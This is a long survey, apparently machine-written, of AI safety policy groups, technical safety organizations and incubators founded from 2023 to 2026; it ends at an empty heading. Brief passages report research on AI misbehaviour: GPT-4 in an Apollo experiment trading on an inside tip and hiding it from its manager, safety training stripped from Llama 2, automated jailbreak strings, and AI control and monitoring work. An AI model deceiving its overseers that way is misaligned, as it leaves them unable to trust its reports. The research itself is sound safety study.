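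The IAPS launch text has changed since it was published. Rethink Priorities announced a body concerned with "frontier" AI, and Matsakis quoted the same word from IAPS that October, but the version now on the institute's site uses "advanced" instead. That version also lists three teams but then refers to work outside "the above four areas." Presumably someone removed a team from the list, most likely the one on AI companies, which is the only June workstream with no successor there.

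The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was still legally part of its parent, Rethink Priorities. The institute's *Governance* page describes it as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a 501(c)(3), so the older charity takes legal responsibility for it. Rethink Priorities also runs the institute's operations, and the charity's board oversees it. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organizations.

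Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4), had no parent organization and, at first, no outside donor. Its co-founders were Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment with his father, and Brad Carson, who had served in Congress. A job listing that Matsakis found in October 2023 said ARI would become one of the major players influencing AI policy. At the public launch in March 2024, Carson and Gastfriend set out three subjects: current harms, such as biased algorithms and election interference; national security, including export controls; and risks that might emerge as AI improves. This program was broader than PauseAI's or AIPI's, and it gave ARI something to discuss with legislators who did not take the risk of extinction seriously.

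SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded in 2023, builds quantitative models of AI risk, rates companies' risk management and helps write the technical standards that regulators rely on. The Safe AI Forum, founded the same year, tries to build a shared understanding of catastrophic risk among people from different countries, including China. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that also started in 2023, neither is mainly trying to pass a particular law.

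### Common donors and the groups' answers

In October 2023 Matsakis reported that most of the new, well-funded AI think tanks in Washington had links to effective altruism. She traced part of the money to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for AI governance, and Rethink Priorities funded IAPS. Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank. A person familiar with the matter said IAPS had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

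IAPS and the Center for a New American Security did not respond to Matsakis. Gastfriend told her he was funding ARI entirely himself. AIPI said its first funding came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, a claim nobody outside the institute could check.

Of the three new groups in the article, only IAPS had a documented link to Open Philanthropy funding. But Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, and Colson, who was trying to distance himself from the movement by 2023, had once co-directed a project to start such groups at every college. Matsakis acknowledged that IAPS and AIPI might disagree on specifics, but she placed them in the same ideological tradition and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside it.

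Her case for a common donor is stronger now that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network and several individuals. Gastfriend's answer about self-funding may have been accurate when he gave it, but the group has since gained outside funders. The records support the claim that the groups' founders and funders come from a shared circle, but they don't show that a funder planned the groups or told them what to propose.

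### 2024 to mid-2025: state bills, watchdogs and publicity

Founders in 2023 had mostly prepared for federal action. Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety, and some of the work moved to the states. In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The CAIS Action Fund, still in its first year, co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to draft and promote it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

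Nick Beckstead, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and Thomas Woodside founded the Secure AI Project, which works mainly on state legislation. State bills suit a small organization because a few specialists can follow one from draft to vote and reuse its text elsewhere. The Secure AI Project also promotes bills in Congress, and the AI Policy Network, another group from this period, concentrates on federal policy.

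Other founders focused on companies instead of legislatures. Tyler Johnston's Midas Project publicizes cases where AI developers cut corners. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers expert guidance and secure communication to employees who want to report a danger. Both kinds of work depend on commitments that developers can break. By 2024 the largest developers had made many, including the scaling policies that ControlAI had attacked the year before, and a watchdog could compare those promises with what the companies did. This work also doesn't require a legislative majority, which may have appealed to people who had just seen a bill vetoed.

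Other groups tried to change what officials and voters heard about AI. The Alliance for Secure AI works mainly on communications in Washington. Its leader, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist, unlike any of the better-documented founders of 2023. In France, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) combined research with courses and public education about extreme risks.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled them because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Reichstadter had a long record of such protest, and in 2022 had climbed a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Stop AI grew out of this dispute with PauseAI rather than from new funding or legislation. It wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than people, while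 PauseAI wants a halt until developers can prove safety.

The announcements from these 18 months are less detailed than those from 2023, and most of these groups are small. Their work clearly shows the shift in subject, but the reasons for it are partly inferred. The CAIS Action Fund's first tax filing, which covered 2023, mentioned both state and federal policy. But it reached the tax authorities only in November 2024, after the fight over SB 1047, so it is unclear how much state work the fund had planned from the start.

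### New organizations in late 2025 and 2026

The newest groups have founders with more varied careers. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher with a laboratory at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, founded Evitable to inform and organize the public about AI's large-scale risks. Technical researchers had been signing open letters since 2023, but few had set up advocacy groups. Evitable was active by March 2026, when it endorsed a declaration organized by the Future of Life Institute.

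In 2025 Carson, by then two years into ARI, started Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman. A network of super PACs called Leading the Future had formed to oppose AI regulation, and Carson and Stewart wanted to campaign for it at every level of government, according to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the group as a 501(c)(4) with ties to three political committees, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. Most earlier founders were responding to the technology or to officials' interest in it, but Carson and Stewart were also responding to organized opposition.

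The Alliance for a Better Future appeals to families and conservatives. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was secretary of health and human resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, and its chairman, Tim Estes, is a technology entrepreneur who runs an AI company. Its launch release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, focuses on suicide and online predators. The group's appeal to parents has little to do with extinction, the main concern of PauseAI and ControlAI. This makes it hard to place in a count of AI safety organizations, but it meets the definition of a policy organization used here because it pushes for rules on AI.

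On June 2, 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced a second sister organization, the Washington-based Frontier Security Institute, to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand and use advanced AI. The institute planned to start with the security of AI models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and AI's effect on stability between countries. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the institute's senior staff. Executive director Isaac Harris served 23 years in the Navy, commanded a destroyer, advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chief operating officer Jeremy Pelter had been acting secretary of commerce, and the research director came from the large policy research organization RAND.

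Three years earlier the Center had hired one former chief of staff to run its lobbying arm, but for the new institute it could recruit a whole leadership team with government experience. The institute is also less adversarial toward developers than most advocacy groups, because it aims to help the government acquire and use AI as well as govern it. Whether that reduces risk depends on how agencies use the help, which can't be determined from a founding announcement.

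### Coalitions and the planned standards body

Several of the largest announcements of 2026 involved coalitions of existing organizations. On March 4 the Future of Life Institute published a set of AI principles backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups, in a release by Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in the 1970s. ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable and the Alliance for Secure AI also endorsed it, but most of the other endorsers are older or broader organizations. The declaration did not create a new organization, but it shows that the new groups had found allies well outside their own circle.

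The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched in Washington on September 15 with more than 50 members from technology, policy, research, investment and philanthropy, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and executive director, Lara Galinsky, co-founded it with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact, which advises donors.

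The Pro-Human AI Coalition plans to coordinate its members' policy efforts, design safe and open AI systems, bring together countries other than the United States and China, test campaign messages, and build demand for better AI products. Its members include established institutions such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital, as well as ARI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The coalition counts as one new organization because it has its own leaders and program. Adding its 50 members to the year's foundings would count ARI twice, since ARI was founded three years earlier and is already counted there.

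In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

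Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned an organization, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They went ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

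In late September, the planners still disagreed over whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them thought had too few resources, according to 李佳 (Li Jia) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They had not settled the membership rules, and they did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to face evaluation in the first round. For senior posts, they were discussing Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, among others. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, were possible scientific advisers, but the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list.

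Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. The example of FINRA only weakly answers his objection, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and the AI companies' plan no longer includes such a supervisor. If the authority opens, it will be a new organization with great influence over policy, but it belongs with the companies' own safety teams in any count because its founders are the firms it would regulate.

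### Government institutes as new employers

Governments were also creating jobs for people who could evaluate AI models or draft standards. Britain's AI Safety Institute had a mission to prevent surprise from rapid advances in AI, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States set up an institute within NIST, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops voluntary standards and tests models for security risks. The European Commission's AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points to three strengths of such institutes that few nonprofits can combine: technical experts on staff, the standing of a government body, and the power to bring companies and other countries together. China's arrangements created fewer obvious openings. The Beijing Institute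 of AI Safety and Governance develops safety frameworks, while the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff of its own, mainly represents the country abroad.

### What the founding records have in common

The table sorts the nongovernmental groups by their main activity in their first year or, for the newest groups, by what they set out to do. It lists the better-known groups and is not exhaustive.

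| Period | Mainly research and advice | Mainly advocacy or campaigning | Both, or another service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | IAPS, SaferAI | PauseAI, CAIS Action Fund, AIPI, ControlAI, ARI, Center for AI Policy | Safe AI Forum |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | None | AI Policy Network, Secure AI Project, Alliance for Secure AI, Stop AI | CeSIA, Midas Project, AI Whistleblower Initiative |
| Late 2025 and 2026 | Frontier Security Institute | Evitable, Public First Action, Alliance for a Better Future | Pro-Human AI Coalition |

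Advocacy groups outnumber research groups in every period. PauseAI was already protesting four months before IAPS opened, so founders did not begin with think tanks in 2023 and turn to campaigning only when Congress failed to act. In 2023 most advocacy groups wanted to reach federal officials or influence an international summit, while later ones also targeted state legislatures, company employees, parents and voters. Some advocacy went under the label "think tank", which AIPI used for work that was largely persuasion.

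Founders came from business, politics and the research organizations around effective altruism more often than from machine learning. Colson and Gastfriend had run companies, Carson had served in Congress, and Krovi had worked there. Krueger is the clearest case of a technical researcher starting a policy group, and Miotti came from a technical company. The later groups draw more on people with careers in government, and more of those people are Republicans. That may reflect a change of administration in Washington as much as a change in the field, since groups that want something from a Republican Congress have good reason to hire people Republicans know.

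Many of the new organizations grew out of older ones or share founders with them. IAPS began as a team within Rethink Priorities, which remained legally responsible for it, so it was not yet strictly a spin-out. The Center for AI Safety created both the Action Fund and the Frontier Security Institute as sister organizations. Stop AI's founders broke away from PauseAI, and Public First Action shares a founder with ARI. PauseAI, AIPI and ARI are the main groups that began without a parent organization. Starting inside or beside an existing organization saves months of paperwork and hiring. It also means that a count of foundings overstates the number of separate groups of people at work, since one person can be involved in several organizations, as Hendrycks is in three.

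Most of these organizations sought to influence policy in Washington, but many were first based elsewhere. AIPI issued its launch release from New York, the Action Fund registered in San Francisco, and IAPS staff worked from San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford. In Europe, PauseAI started in the Netherlands, ControlAI in Britain, and SaferAI and CeSIA in France. ControlAI and PauseAI later began working in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

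## Founding records of technical safety nonprofits and startups

Nearly all the new policy groups are nonprofits, since few customers would pay for a campaign to regulate AI. Technical safety founders can look for investors as well as donors, because companies that build or use AI models will pay for tools that test and secure them.

### Nonprofits

METR had an unusually easy start because it began as a team inside ARC, where Beth Barnes, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, was already testing models in 2022. Early in 2023, OpenAI let her team test GPT-4 before its release to see whether the model could copy itself to other computers and raise money without human help. ARC announced in September that the team would become a separate nonprofit, and the team took the name METR in December. In late 2024, METR published a comparison of AI agents and human experts on seven research-engineering tasks.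 The best agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight.

Marius Hobbhahn and several colleagues announced Apollo Research on May 30, 2023. Hobbhahn came from doctoral research in machine learning, and another founder, Lee Sharkey, had worked on interpretability at Conjecture. The founders wanted to detect deception by testing models' behavior and studying their internal workings. Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, as it was for IAPS, though Apollo was not a spin-out. Five months later, at the Bletchley summit, Apollo presented an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, traded on an inside tip, then hid the reason from its simulated manager.

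Timaeus followed in October 2023. Its founders included Jesse Hoogland, a physicist by training; Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne; and Stan van Wingerden, a former chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading fund. Van Wingerden also sat on the board of Catalyze Impact, an incubator discussed below, and its *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* lists his earlier jobs. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. The founders hoped to use it to see when new structures form inside a network during training, work that would have been hard to sell in 2023.

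Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on information security at Anthropic, founded Palisade Research to show officials and the public what AI systems can be made to do. In autumn 2023 he and his co-authors reported that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates Palisade to 2024, which looks about a year late.

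The later nonprofits include two led by senior academics. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched Transluce in October 2024 to build public tools for understanding AI models. The tools available at launch included a system that writes descriptions of what individual neurons in a model respond to. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, after developing it at Mila, which he had founded. LawZero first aimed to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system could estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

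Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard started Geodesic in Cambridge, England, in 2025. McAleese estimated that it had four full-time-equivalent staff and listed its subject as monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning, a reader can catch a bad plan before the model carries it out.

Most of these founders had done technical research before running an organization, whereas the policy founders of 2023 more often came from business or politics. The difference probably reflects what donors could judge. A grantmaker considering a new interpretability group can read the founder's papers, but has no equivalent record for someone who promises to influence a senator.

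### Companies

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024 as a public benefit corporation to turn interpretability into a product. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company that Ho co-founded, and McGrath had been an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. By December 2024, customers could use the product to find features inside a model (internal patterns that correspond to concepts) and strengthen or weaken them.

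Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and two professors there, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, founded Gray Swan AI to sell defenses and testing. In 2023 the three, with others, had published an automated way to find strings of characters that make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. They presented the company publicly in July 2024. Dan Hendrycks held a stake in it while his Action Fund was co-sponsoring SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Critics said the bill would create customers for Gray Swan, and Hendrycks gave up his stake that July.

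Virtue AI also has academic founders, including Bo Li of the University of Illinois and Dawn Song of Berkeley. It sells automated attacks that test customers' models, and filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. McAleese dates the company to 2024, but *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) places its launch in 2025, the year the company announced its first funding.

Neither Softmax nor Safe Superintelligence set out to sell safety tools to other developers. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video service Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, launched Softmax in March 2025 with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. They study how groups of AI agents might learn to cooperate, as cells do in a body. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI.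 The company's only intended product was a safe superintelligence, so it had nothing to sell in its first year. It still raised $1 billion within three months, because investors valued the founders' records and wanted a share of whatever they might build.

### The mix of nonprofits and companies

McAleese does not record legal forms. The table below sorts his independent technical organizations by legal form, again leaving out university groups and individuals. It adds Safe Superintelligence, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, which he missed. Small groups without a clear legal form count as nonprofits if they were funded mainly by grants, and some of those judgments could be wrong.

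| Year | Nonprofits | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| 2024 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 2025, to September | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The companies' share rose from four of 20 organizations founded in 2021–2023 to nine of 20 founded in 2024 and 2025. If legal form were unrelated to founding date, an increase at least that large would still appear about 9% of the time. Splitting the years where the jump is visible also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The rise is therefore likely but not certain, and it came a year later than the jump in policy foundings.

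Other lists suggest both higher and lower shares of companies. Kidd named six venture-backed security startups that he said had launched in 2025, of which only Virtue AI is in the table. Adding the other five (AISLE, Theorem, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and Ulyssean) would make companies eight of the 11 organizations for 2025, but Kidd was listing only companies. The incubator Catalyze accepted both companies and nonprofits, and only three of the 11 organizations in its winter 2024–25 program presented themselves as companies.

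One likely cause of the rise is that founders began to consider venture capital. In September 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he had not really considered it until recently. He expected a large market to form because people want to know what their models are doing and where they fail. He also warned that investors will eventually want a product, and that founders who hide a safety mission from investors will end up in conflict with them.

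### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Hobbhahn made that remark in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023), published four months after Apollo's launch, and acknowledged his obvious bias. His main premise was that far more people could do useful safety work than existing groups could hire. Apollo's hiring round had convinced him that its rejected applicants could staff several new organizations. He estimated that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as available places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one was for those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. He had no formal method for either estimate and said he couldn't publish the details behind them.

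Hobbhahn didn't think independent research was an adequate outlet, because people with families or established careers rarely accept such insecure work. He also didn't expect existing groups to grow quickly enough. If alignment is as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo program, which employed 400,000, a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow about a thousandfold. Over 15 years, that means growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected powerful AI sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years.

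The argument relies heavily on this analogy. Both projects had a fixed engineering goal and needed huge numbers of people for construction and manufacturing, but nobody knows whether alignment work can be divided among so many people. Growth has also fallen far short of his target. McAleese estimates that technical safety staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025. This supports Hobbhahn's doubts about existing groups, but it also means that a wave of new ones did not produce the growth he wanted.

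The argument also depends on little being lost when an organization fails. Hobbhahn thought this was true because many of the employees would otherwise have done no safety work, and they would leave with new skills. Some readers worried that new groups would keep talent from the large AI companies. He replied that those companies had more money, status and computing power and could hire such people whenever they liked. That is a fair answer to the worry about wasted talent, but it also means a founder may spend two years training researchers and then lose them to Anthropic.

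Hobbhahn answered several objections about what new groups would lack:

- **Research plans.** Critics said that the field needed good agendas more than it needed organizations. Hobbhahn replied that a new team could copy or extend other people's work for a year and develop its own ideas on the way. This leaves out the option of spending the year on the problem itself, and it makes duplicated work likely.
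- **Mentors and managers.** He agreed that mentors were scarce, but many of the best worked at large companies and had little reason to take on beginners. New organizations would give less senior people a chance to learn to mentor and manage. He had also worried about finding operations staff, until he tried to hire some for Apollo.
- **Risk of speeding up AI.** A safety group may turn into a developer, as some think OpenAI did. Hobbhahn noted that a group with less than about $50 million could not train models near the state of the art anyway, and he advised funders to look at founders' records.

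The most informative reply came from Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants. She wrote that the foundation wanted to spend more on AI safety and might fund new groups, but that she had no team yet and that grants for a new organization had to meet a higher bar than grants for the same person's training or career change. In her experience, grants to start organizations, especially ones with young founders, often led to complications that academic grants did not. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, expected to put independent researchers and existing grantees ahead of most new organizations. Cotra's reply suggests that funding for new groups in 2023 was limited at least partly by a shortage of people to read applications, whereas Hobbhahn had guessed that funders would back good teams if asked.

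Another reader had once favored expanding existing groups but came to agree with Hobbhahn after talking to several of them. Large organizations are slower to change direction, and one project's bad reputation spreads to the others. A different reader preferred teams controlled by existing organizations, since every independent group is another place where dangerous information could leak or a rash decision could go unchecked. The choice depends on the kind of work, because an independent group that builds hacking agents to test models has much more dangerous information to leak than one that studies singular learning theory.

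### Kidd's case for founders

By November 2025, when Ryan Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders*, dozens of new groups existed and several incubators were running. Kidd, who co-leads the training program MATS and disclosed that interest, shifted the argument from the number of organizations to the status of their founders. He argued that pay, prestige and access to good offices all favor researchers, so people who could build organizations either stick to research or leave the field. The skeptical, risk-averse temperament that makes someone worry about AI catastrophe also differs from the one that wins over investors.

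Kidd's numbers came from MATS. Mentor applications were growing by 50% a year and trainee applications even faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years, and Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger. One person who starts a research group or training program creates jobs for many others, which Kidd thought no ordinary hire could do. He wanted funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organizations and give examples of what they hoped to see.

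One critic replied that growing the field was a poor reason to found an organization. Someone who only wanted that could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research nonprofit FAR AI, all of which could absorb plenty of people. The critic wanted more organizations led by people who understood the strategic problem and had shown it in writing. Unlike a bad startup, which usually runs out of customers, a bad safety nonprofit can carry on for years if it pleases its donors. The critic expected young founders urged to start something "in AI safety" to mostly build training environments to sell to the large developers. Kidd answered that he knew of two such startups with roots in the field, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The critic replied that selling these environments had only just become profitable and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear.

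Kidd and his critic disagree mainly about whether funders and founders can tell good safety work from bad. If they can, more founders will mean more good work, but otherwise a larger field may just spread effort over easier problems. Kidd pointed out that MATS had cut its acceptance rate from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025, but his critic observed that a program that attracted many status-seekers would show the same decline.

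Other replies to Kidd raised the problems that Hobbhahn had faced in 2023. One experienced researcher thought that founders need to have worked in the field first, since they constantly make hard judgments and have no mentor to defer to. The researcher struggled to think of a successful group without at least one highly experienced founder, and another reader asked whether Apollo had started with one. Apollo is a reasonable counterexample, though one success is little evidence of how most inexperienced founders do.

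One reader argued that the point of founding is to take on a problem everyone else has dropped. METR already ran evaluations and Goodfire already did interpretability, so a fifth evaluations company would add little. The reader worried that incubators and early feedback would steer founders toward these familiar ideas, because they are easiest for a panel to approve. According to another reply, most good safety work already took place inside the large AI companies, which also set the standards of prestige. If so, raising founders' status would take more than podcasts and networking events, two of Kidd's suggestions.

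The strongest argument for Kidd's position came from a supporter. Someone hired by an existing group adds the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's, which may be small, whereas an organization may not exist at all without its founder. The argument is weaker if somebody else would have started something similar, so it applies better to Timaeus than to the fifth evaluations company.

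### How an incubator works: Catalyze Impact

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze Impact in 2023 with Kay Kozaronek, who had co-founded the research group Cadenza Labs, and Gábor Szórád, an experienced operations manager. They reasoned, much as Hobbhahn had, that capable researchers could not find jobs and that existing groups were not expanding fast enough to hire them. Catalyze first planned a $635,000, three-month program for 20 people in early 2024. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, and it ran a cheaper version that winter.

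The program took founders through these steps:

1. **Selection.** More than 200 people applied, according to Catalyze Impact (2025). The organizers looked for researchers with a plan for an organization, and for people with business or operations experience who could join one. The original plan had outside experts judge each proposal on its promise, its path to impact and its ability to grow.
2. **Trial partnerships.** In November and December, participants worked on short projects together online. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, the aim was to find out whether two people could run something together while they developed the idea.
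3. **A decision.** Each participant then chose whether to continue with the partner they had found, and the organizers decided whether the pair was ready.
4. **Building.** From January the teams worked in London, in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI. They could ask for a stipend and book time with mentors and advisers.
5. **First money.** Teams pitched to a circle of donors and investors. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* describes rounds of three to six proposals for nonprofits, each seeking roughly $50,000 to $300,000. Members could choose for themselves or leave the decision to an expert.

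Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organizations. Luthien, founded by the machine-learning engineer Jai Dhyani, wanted to turn AI control into a usable product. AI control means surrounding a model with checks that should hold even if the model is working against its users. Wiser Human, whose founders came from risk management, also worked on control. Anchor Research planned to run AI agents for days or weeks to see whether they drifted from their instructions. TamperSec was building an enclosure for AI hardware that erases a secret key if anyone tampers with it, so that governments could trust reports from chips in another country. Netholabs recorded brain activity in mice, hoping to eventually emulate whole brains. Live Theory and Aintelope had more speculative research programs.

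Two of the 11 did work closer to policy than to technical research, although the incubator had advertised for technical research organizations. More Light protected people who reported dangers inside AI companies, and the AI Leadership Collective planned a fellowship for company employees who wanted better safety practices.

Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta had each proposed a company or nonprofit to automate safety research, and they merged these last two projects almost immediately as Coordinal Research. The founders incorporated Coordinal as an ordinary Delaware company, partly because grant decisions took so long, although Catalyze called it a nonprofit in its results. Mehta wound it down in 2026.

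Catalyze reported in 2025 that participants thought the program had saved them 11 months on average. Participants are poorly placed to know this, and there was no comparison with similar applicants whom Catalyze turned away. The sums raised are firmer evidence. Catalyze originally aimed for at least 30% of the organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. A few months after the program, the three it chose as promising examples were still far below that. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 from the funding circle, Coordinal had raised $110,000 and Wiser Human had raised $15,000.

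The later record is patchy. In September 2025 McAleese listed Luthien with one full-time equivalent, and that November Kidd counted TamperSec among the startups with venture capital. Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective moved from company fellowships to a communications project, for which she and her co-founder found seed funding. A 2026 description of Catalyze, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, gives its total as about 15 organizations, most of which had raised at least $100,000. That total includes groups from outside the first program and has no breakdown, so it does not show how many of the original 11 were still operating. At least one of the 11 had merged and later closed, and another had changed its purpose. This is not a bad outcome for a pilot that cost a fraction of its planned budget.

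In autumn 2025, Catalyze was recruiting staff to run several programs a year starting in 2026. By 2026 it described its main service as customized support for individual founders, so it seems to have moved away from large cohorts, at least for a time.

### Other incubators and their policy founders

Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, works only with startups in AI security, assurance and related infrastructure. It planned its second batch for January to April 2026, with five to ten teams in person. Seldon is a public benefit corporation and raised part of its funding as investment, so its backers may earn a return. An advocacy group would not fit easily into this model because it has no shares to sell and no product.

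Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, runs 5050, a program that helps AI researchers turn safety ideas into companies. The program has the same limit as Seldon. Constellation, a Berkeley research center, runs an incubator that accepts both young organizations and people who have not yet settled on an idea. The incubator's offer does not exclude policy founders, but that is weaker evidence of support for them than a record of backing them would be.

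Halcyon Futures is both a nonprofit and a venture fund, so it can make grants to some founders and invest in others. Kidd credited it with helping to launch Goodfire, Transluce and Lucid Computing on the technical side. He also listed Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems through legislation; Seismic, which works on public awareness; and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops standards for outside audits. Of these incubators, Halcyon most clearly backs both nonprofit and startup founders, and Catalyze does so to a lesser degree.

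Adding the programs' totals together would count some companies more than once. TamperSec had support from Catalyze, Entrepreneur First's defensive technology program and two other funders, while Coordinal went through both Catalyze and 5050. Each program can reasonably claim some credit for the companies it supported.

### Foundings in 2026

The evidence for 2026 is too thin to extend the yearly count. Seldon's second batch is the best sign that people kept founding technical organizations. It would add five to ten companies if every team was new, but accelerators also take startups that are already a year or two old. AVERI opened publicly in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, though Kidd had already named it in November 2025. It belongs with the policy organizations because it designs rules for auditors rather than auditing models. The incubators of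 this period mostly looked for companies, so companies probably remained a high share of new technical organizations in 2026, though a count based on incubator rosters would exaggerate that share.

### What each kind of founder needs

A new policy group needs people, an argument and access to officials. Several technical groups also needed computing power, and their spending on it varied enormously by research subject. A theorist at Orthogonal needs very little, while Coordinal, with a tiny staff, spent about $30,000 on computing in roughly a month of testing its research agents. None of the nonprofits could have afforded to train a model near the state of the art, so most new groups study models trained by others.

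Technical safety groups depend on access to AI companies' models. METR could test GPT-4 before its release only because OpenAI agreed, and a company that grants such access can also withdraw it. Palisade and Transluce avoided this problem in their early work by using models that Meta had published for anyone to download, but these were weaker than the systems that worried them most. Policy groups also depend on access, but they can approach hundreds of legislators, while technical groups have only a handful of leading AI developers to ask.

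Selling a product can free a technical founder from relying on the field's few donors. It also narrows the work to problems that customers already recognize, such as attacks on chatbots. Investors have less reason to fund research on a danger that may appear only in future models, unless they are betting on something else, as with Safe Superintelligence. One reply to Kidd warned that ideas that impress investors may do nothing for safety.

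First results took anywhere from a day to more than a year. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute published a poll on the day it launched, and Transluce released working tools on its first day, after months of preparation. Apollo took five months to produce its first prominent experiment. TamperSec's founder began full-time work in September 2024 and, after two versions of the hardware, had no product to sell yet but hoped to have one by 2025.

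## Fellowship and staff records: where the people went

Many newcomers to AI policy and technical safety now arrive through fellowships. A fellowship typically supports someone for a few months to a year while they learn the work under a mentor or inside an office, then helps them look for a job. Fellowship records can show where people went, including those who joined a government office or an older institute and so don't appear in a count of new organizations. Most of the figures come from the programs' own job postings and calls for applications, which are written to attract applicants.

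### The main programs

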